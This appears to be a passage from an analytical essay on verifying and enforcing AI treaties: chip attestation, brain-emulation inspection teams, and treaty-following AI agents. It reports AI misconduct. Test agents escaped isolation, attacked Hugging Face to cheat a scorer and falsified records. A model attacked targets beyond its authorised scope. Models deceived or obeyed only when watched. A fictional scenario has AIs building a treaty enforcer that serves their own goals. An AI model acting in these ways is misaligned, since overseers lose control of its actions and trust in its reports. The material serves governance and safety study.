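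Baker and colleagues describe the same gap between what governments want to prevent and what inspectors can count. A state might stay under the limit on training operations and still produce a dangerous model, especially as algorithms improve. They doubt that an agreement could hold back a particular capability forever, but they think inspectors can use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against them.

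An AI inspector can apply a rule written in plain words, but that may not fully solve this problem. In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model reports only if a rented property is "severely damaged". The landlord and the tenant could agree on that wording and still disagree about a particular broken door, and the model's verdict would then depend on its training. Rival governments could settle some of these disagreements in advance by running the model on thousands of agreed cases. But sharing more cases would also teach a potential violator more about what the model lets through.

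### Trusting the machine

Both states have to accept the same machine as inspector. The inspected state fears that the machine contains a hidden way to send out secrets, and the other state fears that its rival has rigged it to approve everything.

Part of the answer is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and the chip returns

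$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Code}),\ \mathrm{nonce}),$$

where $\mathrm{Hash}$ is a short fingerprint of the program and $sk$ is a secret key stored in the hardware. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old statement. If the signature is valid, the verifier knows that a genuine chip is running the expected program. She does not know that the program is harmless, or that the chip is free of flaws. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. An agreement between the United States and China could not take the manufacturer's honesty for granted. Baker and colleagues also describe a mixed record for hardware security, with 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies.

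Separate inspection hardware would help, since it could be simple and would not have to compete on speed. Both governments could examine an open design, then choose machines at random to dismantle or use. If a saboteur had altered one of 100 machines, and the governments dismantled ten and used one of the rest, they would have a 10% chance of finding the altered machine and a 1% chance of using it. Altering half the machines would raise the chance of choosing an altered one for use to 50%, but the chance of missing all of them in ten random inspections would be less than one in a thousand. This assumes that an expert who takes a machine apart can recognise the alteration, which is much harder for an advanced AI chip than for a power meter.

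The model also needs vetting. Publishing it lets each side examine exactly what it is relying on, but also lets a violator test data privately until it finds some that the model wrongly passes. Keeping the model secret prevents this testing but brings back suspicion about what the model does.

Baker and colleagues also describe a building that both sides guard. The verifying state supplies and operates the computers inside. The inspected state controls the outer room, blocks radio signals, and searches people as they leave, so that little more than the verdict can get out. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the inspected state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

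## Enforcement teams made of brain emulations

A government that distrusts a foreign-built machine might more readily accept an inspector copied from the brain of one of its own citizens. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests that states could form joint inspection teams from software copies of human brains. The proposal takes up one paragraph of a paper mostly about economics, but it depends on the paper's account of how copying could make a mind trustworthy.

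### Loyalty tests on copies

A police chief can interview an officer, watch her work for years, and still misjudge her. If the officer were an emulation, the chief could save the state of her mind at one moment and experiment on copies of it. Shulman lists psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software as ways to do this. In staged situations, testers could offer one copy a bribe and order another to fire on a crowd. All the copies start with the same motives, so the testers can apply what they learn from a thousand of them to the next million.

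Experience can still change a copy's motives after it starts work. Shulman proposes letting each copy work for a short period, then deleting it and starting a fresh one from the saved state. The copies would have to accept this, so his proposal depends on superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims.

Even extensive testing leaves some doubt. If 10,000 staged temptations produce no betrayal, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if a billion copies each faced one such temptation, that rate would allow up to 300,000 betrayals. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real duty. If an officer agreed a code phrase with a foreign spy agency before her brain was copied, her emulation would pass every test in which nobody used the phrase. Observing the emulation's neural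 activity would help only if the testers could recognise a hidden intention in it.

### Why competition would favour superorganisms

Shulman expects market competition to produce superorganisms even if no government wants them. Owners could copy a skilled emulation cheaply, so they would keep making copies until each one's wages barely covered the rent on its hardware. If one lineage (all the copies descended from one emulation) then got 10% more work from the same hardware, it could outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that lived on their wages could no longer afford to run.

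Willingness to be deleted would be a large advantage in this competition. People work much better when rested and interested, so an owner could save an emulation in that state, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Owners could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods and keep only the best. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist both practices.

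A country could ban such practices, but Shulman doubts the ban would survive foreign competition. He suggests that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If two countries' economies started at the same size, and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the first would be about 20 times as large as the second after a year.

Superorganisms could also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Each ordinary citizen would face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could soon replace the copies it lost. A penalty that restrains a human government might therefore have little effect on a government of copies.

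Shulman thinks only a singleton could hold back these competitive pressures, and superorganisms would make one easier to create. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one saved state, perhaps one copy for every other resident. Such a force could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Loyalty tests would serve either purpose because they select officers who will do what the tester wants, and a dictator would use them to remove anyone who might refuse to shoot protesters.

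### The treaty protocol

In Shulman's example, two states that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology. Each state has a government run by copies from a different superorganism. Joint teams with members from both superorganisms would observe and test every citizen for violations.

| Part of the protocol | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Copies from each party's lineage on every team | Neither state will rely on the other's inspectors alone |
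| An open-source program that protects the copies inside it from tampering | Someone might reprogram or coerce a team member |
| Sensory feeds that all members inspect together | One member might conceal evidence from the others |
| An independent alarm for each member | A member might suppress a report against its own side |
| Short, public messages | A member might send out secrets in code |
| Regular reversion to saved states | Members might remember secrets or change their loyalties |

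Reversion allows a state to let foreign inspectors into a missile base, because they will soon forget what they saw there. This is a form of selective disclosure. Shulman allows the coalition to use the inspectors' information against a state only to punish a violation.

That exception gives states a motive to raise false alarms. A state that wanted to attack its neighbour could ask its own copies to accuse the neighbour of cheating, and copies chosen for loyalty might well agree. If the treaty required alarms from both lineages, the accused state's copies could block every accusation. A larger coalition might avoid both problems by requiring alarms from, say, three lineages out of ten.

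Reversion also makes slow investigations difficult. Suppose a laboratory buys an incubator in March, a virus sample in April and a sprayer in May. An inspector who begins every day in the same state cannot connect the three purchases from memory. Inspectors could leave notes for their successors inside the sealed system, but the notes would gradually accumulate the secrets that reversion is meant to erase.

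As with other machine inspectors, publishing the code does not prove that the host is running it. Joint inspection of the sensory feeds stops team members from deceiving one another, but if the host supplies false feeds, the whole team will still be deceived.

### Why extra copies may add little

Suppose that each inspector misses 10% of violations. If three inspectors make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss a violation is

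$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If the three are copies with identical blind spots, any violation that escapes one escapes them all. The team still misses 10%, and a thousand copies would do no better.

Most real teams would fall somewhere between these cases. Let $c$ be the share of violations that every member is bound to miss, and let $q$ be the chance that a given member misses any other violation. A team of $n$ then misses

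$$c+(1-c)q^n.$$

If each inspector misses 10% overall and $c$ is 1%, then $q$ is about 9.1% and a team of three misses 1.07%. That is almost eleven times the rate for independent inspectors, and adding more members cannot bring it below 1%.

Copies of one inspector would be useful for watching more places at once. But if they all watch the same feed, they may even lose attention at the same moments, because a program that starts in the same state and receives the same input will do the same thing unless its designers add randomness.

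A violator would also look for the inspectors' blind spots. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that an attacker could then exploit across the whole group. A state that stole a copy of an inspector could rehearse its deception on the copy until it worked. The inspectors might then miss nearly every violation hidden this way, rather than 10%, and reversion would stop them from learning from their mistake. Mixed teams would give some protection because the state would also have to fool the copies from other lineages.

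### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman cites, disputes the economic argument in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that in both nature and human organisations, small groups share values more closely than large ones, as a firm has more of a common purpose than a nation. He argues that if shared values were as easy to achieve and as useful as Shulman supposes, large groups should have more of them. Hanson adds that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that better value-sharing would justify somewhat larger organisations, not a worldwide one.

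This historical pattern may be a poor guide to exact copies, because nations cannot copy a loyal citizen or return her to last week's state of mind. Copying and reverting emulations would remove much of the difficulty of keeping values aligned in a police force that works in short shifts. The pattern is better evidence against a single superorganism running a whole economy, because its copies would need years of experience in different jobs.

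Hanson also argues that reliance on a single saved mind would hold back innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge afterwards, and a generalist mind may do each task worse than a specialist. He doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it, so adapting it to new work might also change its loyalties. These points affect the treaty protocol more directly, because inspectors would have to learn about new weapons, and the parties would need to repeat the loyalty tests after each update. If testing took six months, the inspectors' knowledge would always be at least six months old.

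Hanson notes that evolution and culture have already made humans good at working in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further might make minds less agile. Lower agility could matter a great deal for detectives but much less for guards watching a sealed door.

Hanson's alternative is to rely on property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would receive certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, so extending those rights to dealings between related copies would take little extra effort. This weakens Shulman's claim that competition requires devotion to a superorganism. But contracts need a court or some other authority to enforce them, and rival states often lack one that both accept. Hanson's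 alternative could therefore work well inside a country but still leave the two states in the treaty example without an inspector they trust.

### The moral cost of disposable copies

A country of ten million people that assigned one emulated officer to each resident and replaced every officer daily would delete 3.65 billion copies a year. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, the police force would create and end billions of conscious lives a year.

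Shulman looks for a reply in theories of personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to her future self, rather than identity itself. An employer might run a copy of an officer for a day, then delete it and start another from that morning's saved state. Someone who accepts Parfit's view might regard this as no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken evening.

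In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers were divided about a related case, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman acknowledges that the question concerns a later continuation of the traveller, not a "copy-sibling" made from the same original. A deleted officer has no continuation that remembers her last day, so the comparison with a forgotten evening is more convincing for a shift of a few hours than for one of several years, during which she might have formed friendships or changed her mind about the job.

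Shulman adds that an emulation might accept deletion even if it did not believe it would survive. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life and commitments. This makes consent central, but Bostrom and Shulman later warned that consent is not always sufficient. An employer might engineer it, or find one unusually compliant person and copy her to create "an enormous exploited underclass". A government that screened candidates for willingness to die would be doing something very similar.

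None of these replies addresses suffering. A realistic loyalty test might involve threats or torture, and the copy would experience them whether or not a similar emulation survived. Shulman expects that experiments altering the emulation software would leave most subjects impaired or mentally ill.

Instead of deleting the copies, the enforcers could store them and revive them later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like this for early AI systems, so that society could restrict them while they were dangerous and compensate them afterwards. But a stored inspector would still contain everything it had seen, so the inspected state would have to trust whoever guarded the archive.

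### From a wiring map to a working emulation

All of this assumes that a human brain emulation exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer convincingly, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make something up. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A simulated officer could likewise pass familiar loyalty tests and then behave quite differently from the original person in a new situation.

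To make an emulation, researchers would have to record a living brain's activity, map its structure after death, and fit a computer model to the results. The map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of those connections or the electrical properties of each cell. Scientists have complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each neuron.

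The fly is the most advanced example of a brain model built from a nearly complete map. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, linked to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals to the brain model and uses the activity of a few selected neurons to direct the body.

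The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon Systems' ambitious description of this work, but the company's own technical account is more modest. The company set by hand how strongly brain signals affect the body, and separately trained controllers produce the walking movements. The interface uses a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. The simulated visual system has little effect on behaviour. Hunger, hormonal changes and learning are largely missing, and an inspector that couldn't learn would be of little use even for a single shift.

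More complete maps appeared in 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June. Hobbyists used another new map to make virtual flies play video games, and researchers began simulating the brain and nerve cord together, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Mineault examined the popular demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Among the demonstrations whose code he could find, most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration played the music game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had been overtrained on a single track and could not play others.

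Work on mice is much further from emulation, despite the size of the simulations. The largest piece of mouse brain that scientists have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A Japanese and American team has simulated a mouse cortex with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections on the Fugaku supercomputer. The team used general databases of cell types and connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, so the model does not reproduce any particular mouse's brain.

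Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain still don't reproduce a particular person, because no one has the wiring map that would require. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mineault adds that wiring drives behaviour in flies, whose brains are very alike, while learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. Loyalty to a country is learned, so an emulated officer would need the individual details that these simulations leave out.

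Mapping may become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct errors. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 report now suggests about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured labels that distinguish neurons, and AI that traces them. Even if that is right, the map would be only part of an emulation. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse model of a mouse brain feasible within five years and a functional human one about twenty years away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away". These estimates come from people who work in or promote the field, so they may be optimistic.

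### Using AI copies instead

Much of Shulman's protocol could also be used with AI models. Developers can already copy a model exactly, test the copies in staged situations, restrict their messages, and restart them without any memory of earlier work. Two states could each supply a model to a joint team and give each model its own alarm. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector for privately owned computers.

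Bostrom and Shulman think that many treaty tasks would require AI inspectors with human-level ability or better. The inspectors would also need goals that refer to the treaty rather than to themselves. A million copies that want the treaty to hold share one aim, but if each wants to preserve itself, their aims differ and each has a reason to resist replacement. Using AI instead of brain emulations reduces the moral objection but doesn't remove it, because Bostrom and Shulman think that some AI systems very unlike human brains could be conscious.

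An emulation's main advantage over an AI model would be its human past. A government might have observed an officer's conduct for thirty years before copying her, and it would have some idea of how people like her respond to bribery or fear. To judge an AI model, the government would have to rely on the model's training process and tests. Models from different countries might also share more blind spots than two people do, especially if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

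The parties would also have to check each other's models for hidden instructions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two rivals could build one enforcement system together, but the more skilled side might plant a "Trojan horse" that the other could not find. They therefore propose that the less skilled side build the system and the more skilled side inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can build an AI good enough for the job. Governments could more easily trust a domestic enforcement system than one shared with a rival, because they can vet everyone who works on a domestic system.

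## AI agents built to obey a treaty

One way to enforce a treaty is to constrain the agents through which a state acts, so that they refuse orders to breach it. Inspectors, by contrast, report a breach after it has happened. Constraining agents has become more plausible as governments and companies hand over work to AI agents, whose behaviour developers can shape in advance.

### Agents that can break a bargain

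The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe illustrated the problem with two companies that are close to building AGI. They consider splitting their profits if both adopt common safety measures, which would remove much of the reason to race. But if the second company has built its AGI to maximise the value of the company's shares, the AGI could set up another AI program that secretly earns money and sends cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the second company's accounts, so the first would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. The AGI might also corrupt the courts. Because of these risks, the first company turns down the deal, even if the people running the second meant to keep it.

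In the one-shot condition, $G \le pL$, such an agent lowers $p$ by hiding the cheating and lowers $L$ by putting the assets out of reach.

O'Keefe's remedy is "law-following AI", agents that do what their owners ask unless that would break the law. Both companies would promise to use only such agents and would instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the agents. The companies would resolve any ambiguity in favour of more restraint, and neither could use AI in a dispute with the other unless both had equal access to it. O'Keefe doubts that even these measures would be completely reliable.

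In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to states. They worry about AI "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to its legal promises. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it, or hesitate for fear of arrest abroad. A henchman has no such reasons to hesitate, and it might break a treaty without any order because it calculates that its government would benefit. Foreign governments could not easily tell whether its government had ordered the violation, and they might assume it had. Even an honest government would then find it harder to convince others that it will keep its promises.

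### How a treaty-following agent would decide

Under this proposal, states would agree on limits for their AI agents and require the agents to follow the treaty's text. The text could be much longer than an ordinary treaty, since an agent can search all of it whenever it needs to. Negotiators could write separate rules for a particular military base or undersea cable.

Maas and Olasunkanmi outline one way to build such an agent from existing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would:

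1. look for anything in the goal, or in its own plan, that might breach the treaty;
2. find the relevant provisions and work out their plausible meanings;
3. consult other international law or a tribunal's rulings if the text is unclear;
4. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the legal risk that the treaty allows;
5. refuse if the risk is too high, and otherwise go ahead.

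If an agent may take actions with up to a 5% risk of breaching the treaty, and its estimates are accurate, a hundred actions just under that limit will produce about five breaches. A much lower limit would prevent most of these, but the agent would also refuse a lot of harmless work. A full legal analysis before every action would use too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on quick judgement in routine cases and reuse stored reasoning from similar ones.

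Under this proposal, the treaty would work like the documents that AI companies already use to shape their models' behaviour. The proposal does not rely on the agent respecting the law or fearing punishment. The agent should consider whether an action is lawful, rather than the consequences of a violation for its government. An agent that considered only those consequences could still break the treaty on its government's behalf.

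### An order to hide a data centre

Suppose a treaty requires each state to declare every data centre above a certain size. A ministry builds one in a disused mine. It tells its AI purchasing agent to buy cooling equipment through a shell company and describe the site as a cold-storage warehouse.

Buying cooling equipment is lawful, but the false description prompts the agent to look further. It searches the register of declared sites and does not find the mine. The ministry argues that it need not declare a data centre until the chips arrive. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that this reading is correct, it puts the risk of a breach at 80% and refuses. It offers to order the same equipment openly once the ministry has declared the site.

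The other state learns nothing from this refusal, because a treaty-following agent, as Maas and Olasunkanmi define it, declines to take part in a breach but has no duty to report one. The ministry can still give the job to human staff and accept the risk that one of them will reveal the breach.

It could also divide the job among several agents, with one buying pumps, another registering a company, and a third applying for permission to build a warehouse. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a team may judge its own part lawful even when the whole project breaches the treaty. If the treaty lets agents accept a 5% risk of a breach and each part seems to carry a 4% risk, every agent will proceed. The treaty could require agents to ask what a task is for, but officials could lie, and an agent that received a convincing forged declaration for the mine would buy the equipment.

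### Who interprets the treaty

By default, the agent would apply the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose", and considers how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. Maas and Olasunkanmi find nothing in the convention that explicitly excludes a machine as an interpreter. The agent's interpretation would govern its own conduct but would not bind anyone else.

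AI models can already produce respectable legal arguments. In the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary international case, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. It is harder to know whether a model reasons in the way it describes. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models to identify unwritten rules of international law. The models described the correct method, which is to examine what states do and what they believe the law requires. When the researchers pressed them, the models turned out to have run a general literature search instead.

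Some provisions will have two defensible interpretations, one of which favors the agent's own government. A government's lawyers would normally argue for that interpretation, and few governments would want agents less loyal than their lawyers. But if each side's agents follow the interpretation that favors their own government, the two sides will in effect follow different treaties.

Someone could also forge evidence of how states have applied the treaty. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A treaty could reduce this risk by restricting agents to an authenticated archive.

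States could also set their own rules of interpretation and appoint a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance to give the agents precedents. Agents on both sides would then interpret the treaty the same way, at least on points the tribunal had covered. But the tribunal's rulings might drift from what the governments intended, and the governments might then withdraw.

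### Checking another state's agents

A government that promises to use only treaty-following agents has to prove that it does. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that inspectors could confirm that each data centre runs an approved, unaltered model. They could also compare a model's energy use with its written reasoning, since unexplained computation might indicate hidden reasoning. Alternatively, agents could have to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare samples of their legal judgements with those of an independent AI. Each new version of a model would need its own approval.

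These checks depend on the same imperfect methods for verifying hardware and software as other AI agreements, but they could ease the transparency-security trade-off. A state would mainly need to know which model its rival is running and how that model behaves in tests, whereas without treaty-following agents it might have to see every order the rival gives to its AI, including military secrets. But inspectors would need access to the model to run those tests, and they could use that access to look for ways to deceive it.

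### Who answers for a breach

If an agent breaks the treaty anyway, the injured state needs someone to hold responsible. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, existing law does not directly attribute an AI agent's actions to a state, and states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm. States arguably have a duty to take care that agents on their territory do not harm others, but an agent could break a treaty without harming anyone.

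Maas and Olasunkanmi think existing law could cover these cases. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its official bodies do, even when they disobey instructions, and for what others do under its direction or control. An AI agent that runs on a government's computers, follows its prompts and stops when the government switches it off fits this description fairly well. According to the commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", but Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people still deploy and instruct the agent, which may be enough.

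The treaty could state that anything a state's AI agents do counts as an act of that state. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might conclude that a treaty between states does not apply to it. Maas and Olasunkanmi advise against making agents legal persons under international law, because that would make it less clear that the governments using them are responsible.

### One AI for both rivals

Rivals could go further and jointly build one AI to carry out their bargain. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 100, the contest would destroy 20 of it, and the stronger state has a 70% chance of winning. The contest is worth 56 to the stronger state and 24 to the weaker one. Both would do better by sharing the whole prize, as long as the weaker state received between 24 and 44. But once the stronger state is far enough ahead, it can break the agreement and keep everything. If a joint AI controlled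 the prize and reliably divided it 65 to 35, the weaker state would no longer need to trust its rival's future leaders.

Both states would have to trust the AI's goals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side build the system and the more skilled side inspect it, but this would help only if the inspectors could recognise a hidden goal.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines such an arrangement going wrong. In one of its endings, superintelligent AIs working for the United States and China negotiate a treaty and design a joint successor called Consensus-1. Its official purpose is to enforce the treaty, and both countries gradually move to tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1. But the original AIs don't share their countries' goals, and they design Consensus-1 to serve their own goals instead. It eventually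 wipes out humanity. Two governments could confirm that every machine runs the agreed software and still not know what that software will do once it has control. The story illustrates this real gap in the plan, but it is not evidence that such a takeover would happen.

### Whether agents keep to rules

Published tests mostly measure how often agents obey ordinary law without special training to do so. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on websites that prohibit automated copying. Under neutral instructions, the agents complied less than 5% of the time. Such instructions give an agent little reason to look for a prohibition, so an agent built to obey a treaty should do better.

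*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents chose copyrighted material far less often when users told them to obey copyright law. When users told them to ignore it, violations rose sharply among open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while companies' closed models were less affected. People given no instruction about copyright performed about as well as the closed models, and people told to comply did better than any model. This sensitivity to instructions is a serious weakness in a treaty-following agent, because the government giving the instructions is the party the treaty has to restrain.

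*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Putting a rule in a model's standing instructions did not ensure compliance, and financial incentives and pressure from managers each caused large failures. Stating the penalty could encourage violations, because it turned a legal duty into a calculation of costs and benefits. Penalties are supposed to make governments calculate in this way, but an agent that does the same adds no safeguard. It will help with a breach whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty ($G > pL$), which is when its refusal matters most because the penalty no longer deters the government.

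Better training might improve these results. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in a document that one leading developer uses to shape its models. But *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an agent might learn to obey only when it detects monitoring. It cites experiments by Anthropic in which models with harmless business goals still used deception.

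Tests would therefore have to closely resemble real work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) checks whether agents break European Union law in response to innocent requests, but it does not yet cover multi-step tasks, such as building a secret data centre. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends that independent testers examine agents as well as the companies that make them, and that researchers study how agents behave in actual use.

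### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Most joined the attack at least partly to find out how the test was scored, because they were trying to get round a check that OpenAI was not using.

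More than 90% of the 533 agents already active when the attack began joined in. METR concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but went ahead because it might help the group cheat. An agent built to follow a treaty would need to reliably refuse to breach it, since recognising a breach would be useless on its own.

The incident also suggests that inspectors could not safely rely on agents' own records, or assume that agents working for the same government would expose one another. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, although the examples it found were small tests. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks so that others could learn from the attempt.

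METR's findings come from three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the data. Hacking was part of the agents' assignment, and nobody had trained them to follow a treaty, so the 90% figure cannot be used to predict how often a foreign ministry's agents would misbehave.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, carried out none in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra attacked targets even after the testers had said that anything not listed was off limits. It sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of bounds, then proceeded because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly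 forbidden it. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that more capable agents will be more obedient.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests and tended to exceed its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Testing caught the problem before release, and the company was willing to delay the product, but a government that feared falling behind a rival might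 be less willing.

A treaty may require far greater reliability than a commercial product does. If a government ran 1,000 agents that each made 100,000 decisions a year, and one decision in a million breached the treaty, there would be 100 breaches a year. Testers would need about three million realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the breach rate was no higher than one in a million. An agreement on fishing quotas might survive 100 small breaches, but a single breach might end an agreement not to attack nuclear command systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that current agents are too unreliable for their proposal and are counting on better ones.

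### Agents held in reserve

A state could use treaty-following agents where inspectors are looking and unconstrained ones elsewhere. Maas and Olasunkanmi respond that large data centres are hard to hide from rivals who can monitor energy use, track chips and recruit spies. They also suggest that a treaty could cover every AI agent on a state's territory, so that a government could not pass forbidden work to a friendly company.

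This answer is convincing for violations that need a lot of computing power, such as a secret programme to train advanced AI, but much less so for falsifying purchase records, which a few agents on a single server could do. A state with access to the original model could also retrain a copy to ignore the treaty, then briefly run it on the same computers as the approved version. To prevent this, inspectors would have to continuously monitor what those computers were running.

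Treaty-following agents could make a treaty harder to violate. If they managed a government's accounts, purchasing and electricity supply, they would refuse to help hide a violation, and the violators would have to work around them. This protection would be weak at first, while human officials still did most of the work, but would strengthen as governments came to depend on their agents.

### Obedience that defeats the purpose

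Literal obedience to a treaty can be too restrictive or too permissive. Suppose a treaty meant to keep two countries safe forbids each side's AI agents from entering the other's computer networks. If a dangerous AI escapes from a laboratory in one country, the other country's agents could stop it within minutes by entering the laboratory's network, but the treaty's wording forbids this. If a treaty instead limits the number of chips in each data centre, an agent might help to build ten centres side by side, each just below the limit.

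Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that agents interpret a treaty's wording in light of its purpose, which negotiators should explain in detail. If a provision has two possible meanings, the agent should choose the one that makes the treaty effective. This could stop the ten data centres. But if agents could enter a foreign network whenever they judged that the treaty's purpose required it, a government could use that exception to excuse sabotage. Astra's behaviour in the British tests also shows the risk of letting an agent ignore a limit because it expects no harm.

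A safer rule would let agents use the treaty's purpose as a reason to refuse something the wording allows, but never as a reason to permit something it forbids. Only the tribunal, or both governments together, could grant an exception. Negotiators could provide for foreseeable emergencies, for example by letting agents enter a network with the host government's consent. In an unforeseen emergency, the agents might have to wait for permission while the dangerous AI continued to spread.

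## Continuous surveillance of whole populations

Treaty-following agents would not stop a person who can build a weapon by hand. If such weapons became easy to make, a few private citizens could destroy cities even if every government kept its agreements. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that stopping them would take, among other things, preventive policing, which means intercepting people before they carry out a prohibited act. In the extreme case, this would require watching everybody all the time.

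### The vulnerable world hypothesis

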